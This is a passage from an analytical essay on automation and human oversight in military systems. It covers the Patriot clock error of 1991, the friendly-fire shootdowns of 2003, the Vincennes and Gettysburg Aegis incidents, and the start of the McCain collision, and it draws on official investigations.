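GAO's figures fit a cut after 23 binary places, which would leave one bit for the sign. The computer would then have stored 0.1 as about 0.0999999046, losing about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

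3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO also listed how far this error moved the range gate. The last column below gives a simple estimate, the time error multiplied by GAO's figure for a Scud's speed, about Mach 5 (1,676 metres per second).

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at Mach 5 (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
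| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

GAO does not explain the gap between its distances and the simple estimate. All its distances fit a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so GAO probably assumed a higher missile speed in its table than in its text.

GAO's explanation is also incomplete. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needed only the short interval between two moments. If both times had been wrong by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other would have cancelled the error. Presumably some parts of the software converted time more accurately than others, but GAO does not say so.

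Israeli data showed that the Patriot's range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation, or 2.5% an hour. Army officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its shift was about 250%. Whatever the missile's exact speed, the battery had probably been unable to track Scuds for more than three days.

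### Who knew about the error

The Israelis found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The Israeli data reached the Army's Patriot office in Alabama on 11 February 1991. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual and did not use the data to work out when tracking would fail, although the calculation was simple. On 21 February they warned Patriot units that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long, assuming that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail.

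On 25 February a Scud hit an Army barracks near Dhahran. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot was fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software arrived the next day.

Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that the Army did not prioritize the correction because specialists doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging transport in wartime. Both may be true, but the crew did not need new software to avoid the failure. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. A message telling crews to restart at least every few hours would have been enough.

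The Army made this assumption because it had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down aircraft flying at up to Mach 2 and to move on after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, where batteries stayed in one place to protect airfields and ports from missiles flying more than twice as fast, a rounding error that hardly mattered in the original role became fatal.

An accurate clock would not have guaranteed that the battery hit the Scud. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but MIT Technology Review notes that a congressional investigation in 1992 found far fewer successes. After the war, the Army tested the system for other faults that might appear during long runs. But Hawley thinks the Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent about automatic mode. There had been reports of crews nearly attacking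 friendly aircraft, though he calls these anecdotal. The Army nevertheless used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

In 2003 the Army sent Patriots to Kuwait and Iraq to defend against ballistic missiles. Shooting down aircraft was not generally part of their mission, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew got no reply from the aircraft to their identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

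The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered so many types from around the world that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms.

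IFF should have prevented the attack. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form, would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile. Ground staff had checked the IFF equipment before the engines started, and the navigator later checked the switches, but there is no firm evidence that the equipment answered any signal during the flight. The investigators thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

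All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the current codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, having the codes would probably have made no difference. The missing communications equipment may have mattered more, because with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

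The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that Patriots were in automatic mode at the time, whereas the Ministry writes that the crew launched the missile. If the battery was in automatic mode, it would have fired unless the crew stopped it within a minute.

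US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and punished nobody. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

### The F-16

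Pilots soon came to fear the Patriots. When Patriot radars locked on to their aircraft, some pilots made violent manoeuvres, released chaff to confuse the radar and called control aircraft to have the lock broken, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quotes Central Command as saying that the missile damaged the battery's radar, though some later accounts say the pilot destroyed the battery.

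The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that the pilot thought the battery was an enemy one. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it a day after a Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for such a missile. The incident could have made crews quicker to fire in self-defence, although I know of no evidence that it did.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. They kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone readied a launcher.

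On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The battalion's coordination centre also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone more confident that the threat was real. The centre ordered two missiles fired at what was actually White's jet, and he was killed.

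Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the computers were still in automatic mode and had classified a track as a ballistic missile, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot in the rush.

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Theodore Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* explains how this could happen. A radar measures distance by timing how long an echo takes to return. If two similar radars track the same aircraft, one may pick up an echo of the other's pulse and start timing from the wrong moment. A hypothetical error of 100 microseconds would make the measured distance wrong by 15 kilometres.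 A series of such errors can look like the track of a ballistic missile. Postol calls his explanation of what happened in Iraq a guess, but it fits Hawley's account.

According to Hawley, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker as it neared the place where the target should have been, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

If Postol is right, the second battery's report was poor confirmation, because its radar was the same type as the first battery's and may have helped create the false track. Independent sensors gave the command posts of 1979 and 1980 a much better check.

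Investigators disagreed about the crews' responsibility. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, but its public summary did not say which ones. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the end Central Command disciplined nobody. According to a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the computer recommended a launch and an operator approved it "without independent scrutiny of the information available".

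That is hard to reconcile with a launcher firing automatically. Hawley's version seems the most useful because it explains how a safeguard commanders had just introduced could fail. It also fits Central Command's finding that the order came from the centre, since in practice an order to make the launchers ready was an order to fire.

### Three incidents in twelve engagements

Ding counts these three incidents as 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. He includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired, though the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. Hawley counts only the engagements in which Patriots fired, which gives two in 11, or 18%, the same figure as the Army Research Laboratory's.

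The Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. The friendly fire therefore does not show that automation simply failed.

The board found three main shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it. The communication links between air-defence systems were also inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that base rate, even a very small error rate was dangerous, because the board estimated that the coalition's roughly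 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Before the shootdowns, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but, as Ding notes, the Army neither corrected this nor told operators about it in training. After the shootdowns, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that the radar should be able to tell an aircraft from a missile. He was less sure that the software properly used the radar's information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

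### Hawley's argument about crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, then studied the crews.

Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the operators can stop a launch but don't know enough about the system to recognise when they should. Army training had consisted largely of routine drills, which taught crews to follow procedures but not to judge an unusual track.

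Hawley had made this argument in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the friendly fire. One of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003. But no better-trained crew faced the same situations, so we cannot know how much better training would have helped.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had too little time and information. This objection is serious in the case of the Tornado. The Patriot crew had no IFF reply, a poor link to headquarters and a minute to decide, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. But the RAF inquiry thought that even a short delay would probably have corrected the classification, and a crew with practice in false alarms might have been more willing to wait. Better training seems more likely to have helped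 in the case of the F/A-18, because the officer needed to know only that making a launcher ready in automatic mode would fire it.

Hawley is not confident that training can solve the problem. He writes that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and then suddenly taking over, and that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job. He still thinks automatic mode is necessary against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to control each shot.

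### What changed after 2003

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, took away their crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles needed intercepting during the campaign, so nobody found out how much harm this could have done. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017, although Hawley notes that there is often too little time to ask the Air Force for permission.

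The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army upgraded the Patriot's software and displays, and added checks before a launch. Trainers began to use incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. According to a later Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic.

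This rule requires manual control only for targets that the software has classified as aircraft, so it would not have protected either plane in 2003. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18's false track as a ballistic missile, so a crew following the manual could have engaged both automatically.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on the Patriot and other weapons, argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely set once a military fields a system. Hawley similarly blames waterfall development for leaving problems until it was too late to redesign the Patriot. But the Army could have changed some of the causes without redesigning the system, such as the broad rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles and the content of the training.

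By 2017 the Army had made only some of those changes. Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

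## Aegis warships: the Iranian airliner of 1988 and the American jet of 2024

The Patriot crews of 2003 had little information beyond their own radar data. A warship with Aegis, the US Navy's main combat system for air defence, has a long-range radar, a room full of specialists, and data links to other ships and aircraft. Even so, Aegis crews have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them at least twice. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American fighters and destroyed one.

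### What Aegis does and what the crew decides

The fullest account of the Vincennes incident is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed within a month. General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments, and the three men disagreed on some important points.

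The Aegis radar finds an aircraft, and the system's computers work out the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, assign it a track number and share the track with other ships. The computers also send out IFF signals automatically. Once an officer has ordered a shot, they control the radar beams that guide the missile to its target.

The crew had to decide what kind of aircraft they were tracking. Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Identification friend or foe (IFF) signals gave only limited help. An encrypted Mode IV reply was conclusive, but only friendly forces could send one. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode II, but they also used Mode III, the ordinary mode for airliners, so a Mode III reply could come from either. On the Vincennes, only the captain or the tactical action officer could authorise a shot.

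Four large screens showed the officers a map with symbols for ships and aircraft. The screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console. The captain, Will Rogers, did not usually look at that read-out. He relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read it.

### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and both attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. The year before, an Iraqi pilot had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the air force.

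On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a Vincennes helicopter. Rogers took the cruiser north, and at 10:13 Iranian time the crew opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The table shows what Aegis recorded, with distances in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Distance | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
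| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | Aegis changes its track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | Crew sends the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | Operator reports an IFF code that F-14s use |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Headquarters agrees that the ship may fire, after a warning |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
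| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent follow within the minute |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 | over 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

The crew first labeled the aircraft "assumed enemy" because standing instructions required it for anything that took off from Iran. The identification supervisor checked a list of airline schedules for the flight but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

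At 10:20 the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced it on the internal circuit. Another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen. Rogers's adviser on air warfare then told the task force's headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Headquarters had no working data link for checking the report.

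One officer doubted the label. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. At about the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

The radio warnings had little chance of working. The crew sent about half of them on a military frequency, which airliners did not answer. They sent the rest on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to it, because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control. The warnings gave a course and speed but no flight number, so the pilots might not have known the ship was calling them. The ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it to reach air traffic control could take an hour.

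Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. Meanwhile, the ship's air defence officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button when Aegis prompted him to select a weapon, and a colleague who was waiting for him requested a guidance beam more than 20 times. The air defence officer found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

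Afterwards the crew reported shooting down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. According to the ship's tapes, the aircraft was climbing through more than 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, inside its airway. It had sent only an ordinary Mode III code.

### Where the F-14 came from

Fogarty found a convincing explanation for the false IFF code. When the supervisor manually sent an IFF query to an aircraft, the equipment accepted replies only from the distance he had set by selecting the aircraft on his screen. This range gate did not move with the aircraft. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew away from the airport. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

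The main Aegis computer never attached the Mode II code to the airliner, so the system held the correct information while the supervisor was announcing the wrong code. The problem was more a design flaw than a malfunction, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy make the gate follow the selected aircraft.

Crowe thought the mistake was not critical, because without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy. I doubt this, because headquarters would then have been approving a shot at an unknown aircraft, and the officer who suggested it was an airliner would have had much less to argue against.

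There was some reason to guess that the aircraft was an F-14. Airlines had ten flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, but the only one before 12:40 was Flight 655, which should have left at 9:50. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the airport, and on each of the two previous days it had begun at about 10:30. Somebody who assumed that the 9:50 flight had already left might reasonably have expected an F-14. But there was much less reason to assume that an F-14 was attacking. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and there was no record of Iranian F-14s dropping bombs.

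### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty could not fully explain the reports that the aircraft was descending, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which somebody who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. This describes the coordinator's behaviour well. He was in his first battle, had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, and had taken the lead because he thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak. But the theory could explain almost any mistake made under pressure, and it does not show where the crew got a figure like 7,800 feet.

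The displays made it easier to misjudge whether an aircraft was climbing, because operators had to compare one altitude reading with the next. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out only the range, which others took for altitude. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. But the displays cannot fully explain the mistake, since two glances at the read-out would have shown the altitude rising. Crist pointed out that Rogers's adviser had a read-out directly in front of him and never checked it.

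Rogers had a different explanation. Aegis had first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis automatically switched to that number. Three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anybody on the Vincennes who typed in the old number would then have seen the strike aircraft's readings.

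Dotterway (1992) supported Rogers in her master's thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She compared the figures that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

Fogarty's timeline contains some evidence for this theory. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner. Two operators also remembered the altitude starting to fall when the airliner was 20 to 25 miles away, a distance it reached in that same minute. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the theory concerns a different number, 4474.

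Other details count against it. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was probably gone by the time the coordinator made his last reports. The coordinator also remembered that the number had changed. Witnesses' memories are poor evidence here, because some seem to be of events after the missiles hit. One man recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but according to Fogarty it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell into the sea.

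The two explanations are compatible. Somebody may have read the wrong aircraft's figures at 10:22, and the coordinator may have kept reporting a descent without looking again. That seems to fit the evidence best, but nobody can prove it because the ship did not record what the crew said on its internal circuit.

### The rules and the captain

The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, except against an aircraft that showed hostile intent or had committed a hostile act. The accompanying orders said, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. To a captain who took that warning seriously, a steady climb along an airway with a civilian code did not prove that an aircraft was harmless. Flight 655 could hardly have proved it except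 by answering the radio or turning away.

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all traffic from Iran as an assumed enemy.

Under the same rules, the captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat. It would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and he considered the F-14 a poor weapon against ships. Some of his crew identified it from its code as a regular airline flight, and an observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft, but nobody seems to have told the crew of the Vincennes. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship and his crew were fighting gunboats, but it shows that people could look at the available data and not see an attack.

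Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired. Crist thought it might have been "pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Crist and Fogarty have the better argument. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the point at which he had planned to shoot, because he wanted more evidence, and the reported descent was the main new evidence he received.

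Fogarty found that Rogers had acted "in a prudent manner" and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Both conclusions seem too generous to Rogers. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and much of what he heard was wrong. But he had reorganised his crew in a way that weakened the checks on that information. His adviser on air warfare had to talk to headquarters by radio as well as assess the threat, and an inexperienced officer held the post meant to provide a second opinion. Fogarty also recorded, without comment, that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight.

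Nobody was punished. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, officials faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for passing information to Rogers without checking it properly. A memorandum in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of somebody whose name is illegible.

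### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg and the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that was attacking ships with missiles and drones. The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of supply ships had earlier cut the two ships' planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

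Air Force Times reconstructs the night of 21 December from the Navy's investigation. At about 5 p.m. the carrier launched an attack on Yemen, which the Gettysburg's crew had not helped to plan. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9, the crew was without Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders switched some of the attacking jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with his concerns.

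As the jets returned, the Gettysburg's crew had very poor information about the aircraft around them. They had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft had a fault. The cruiser's IFF was also malfunctioning, but nobody had told the watch that was taking over, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew took them for cruise missiles aimed at the ships.

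At 11:25 p.m. the crew fired at the first jet. Its two airmen were watching the cruiser and at first thought it was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later pulled them from the sea. Within about a minute of firing at the first jet, the crew fired at the second. Its pilot accelerated and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

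The strike group's lawyer was the first person in its command to notice something wrong, when he or she saw markers for friendly aircraft on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### The faults that the Navy's summary left out

IFF and Link 16 should have been two separate ways to recognise the jets, but on the Gettysburg both had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF display was sometimes out of date, and sometimes did not show replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted form, or did not match them with tracks from the network that combines different ships' radar data. The crew did not properly report these faults to their superiors, and the strike group did little to address them.

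On a screen, an aircraft that does not reply looks the same as one whose reply the receiver fails to show. The crew could have allowed for this if they had known that the IFF was broken, but the investigators found that they had a "false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a similar problem, though in that case the fault was probably in the aircraft.

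The software fault in how Aegis worked with IFF extended well beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", TWZ reports. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

None of this appears in the public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). It cites a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up when they see a mistake), and of cohesion across the strike group. The full investigation supports all of these findings, and officers discussed the software with reporters on the day of the release, so the Navy was not hiding the faults. But someone who read only the summary would think the problem was people and more training would solve it. The Aviationist even wrote that no mechanical failure had contributed,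 a few paragraphs before describing the faults in the IFF and the early-warning aircraft's radar.

Despite the faults, the crew was partly to blame. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Working IFF would very probably have prevented the shootdown, but the crew might also have prevented it if it had known that the IFF was broken and where its own aircraft were.

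The investigators called Hodges's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", though they added that people at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that Hodges had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour according to The Washington Times, though some reports present his departure as a consequence of the shootdown. The Navy has blacked out any mention of punishments.

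### What 36 years changed

Both Aegis crews expected an attack, and both treated the lack of a reassuring signal as a sign of one. The Vincennes crew got no answer to a radio call, and the Gettysburg crew got no IFF reply. In both cases, somebody nearby had better information that did not reach the captain in time. The crew of the Sides had read the airliner's code, and in the Gettysburg case the lawyer had seen the friendly markers.

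People can make this kind of mistake without Aegis. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly mistook three American F-15Es for enemy aircraft and shot them down over Kuwait. But fighter pilots depend on IFF, radar and instructions from the ground, so this was purely human error only if that equipment was working and the instructions were correct.

The role of software changed between the two Aegis cases. In 1988 Aegis measured the airliner's flight correctly, and the weak points were the controls and displays the crew used. By 2024 the Navy had added better encryption and networks, which should have made it much easier to recognise a friendly jet. But they also gave the crew more equipment that could fail without anyone noticing, and some of it failed in this way.

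The Navy also called Rogers prudent and Hodges imprudent, although Rogers's ship had killed 290 people and Hodges's had killed no one. Hodges arguably had less excuse, because his targets were American jets whose return he could have known about. But the Navy also had more reason to defend Rogers, since blaming him would have meant accepting more responsibility for killing foreign civilians. In 2024 the victims were its own airmen, some of whom were angry that nobody seemed to be held accountable. Their accounts of the shootdown were on social media months before the Navy published its findings.

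## Steering software, uncrewed boats and collisions at sea

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait after its crew mistakenly thought their steering had failed. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The Gettysburg's crew had made the opposite mistake, believing that broken equipment was working.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency that investigates transport accidents, listed 27 findings in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints them. The electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts of the steering all worked.

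### A backup mode without a safeguard

In 2016 the Navy had replaced the McCain's traditional controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which put the throttles and much of the steering on touch screens. The system would let as few as three sailors navigate a destroyer from a bridge that might otherwise hold a dozen. Miller, Rose and colleagues describe several early faults in their investigation of the collision for the news organisation ProPublica. One component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some before the total got that high.

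The McCain's system issued 63 alerts in August 2017. Most were about the steering, and most were cleared quickly. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the system, and programmers were waiting in Singapore to check it.

After another false alarm at about 4:35 that morning, Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) explains that in this mode the wheel works through analogue circuits instead of the steering computer. Sanchez and two other captains had agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

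But backup mode also removed a safeguard. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering passes from one station to another only after the sailors at both press a button. In backup mode, a sailor at any station can take control without confirmation from the station that has it. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez apparently did not understand the risk it created, and according to Miller and colleagues, the Navy did not fully understand it either.

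### Three minutes and 19 seconds

At about 5:20 the McCain was overtaking the tanker at around 20 knots. Sanchez noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to control course and speed at the same time. Bordeaux had steered the ship alone only six times. Sanchez ordered him to keep the wheel while Dontrius Mitchell took over the throttles at the next console, the lee helm.

Steering also passed to Mitchell during the handover. The NTSB concluded that somebody at the lee helm had probably taken it by mistake, although Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor all denied touching anything that could have transferred it. The system's logs recorded no malfunction. According to the report, as quoted by Professional Mariner, the steering changed from backup to computer-assisted mode at the same moment. This fits the NTSB's explanation, because the lee helm had no wheel and could steer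 only by computer.

Both men's screens showed which station was steering, but only in a small box of green text little bigger than ordinary print. When Bordeaux turned the wheel and nothing happened, he called out a loss of steering. Mitchell did not know that he was now supposed to be steering.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder about three degrees to the right to keep the ship on course. When steering control moved away from the helm, the rudder went to zero, and the ship began to turn slowly left, towards a tanker less than 0.3 nautical miles away.

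Unlinked throttles then made the turn worse. The throttles for the McCain's two propeller shafts are normally "ganged", or linked so that they move together. To hand over speed control, sailors had to transfer each shaft separately. They had transferred only the left one when Bordeaux called out, and by the time they transferred the other, the throttles were no longer linked. Mitchell remembered ticking the box that links them, but the Navy and the NTSB both found that they stayed unlinked. When an officer ordered 10 knots, Mitchell slowed only the left shaft.

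The table combines the Singapore investigators' headings with the times in Miller and colleagues' account. Some of the times are approximate.

| Time | Heading | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | about 228° | Steering passes to the lee helm |
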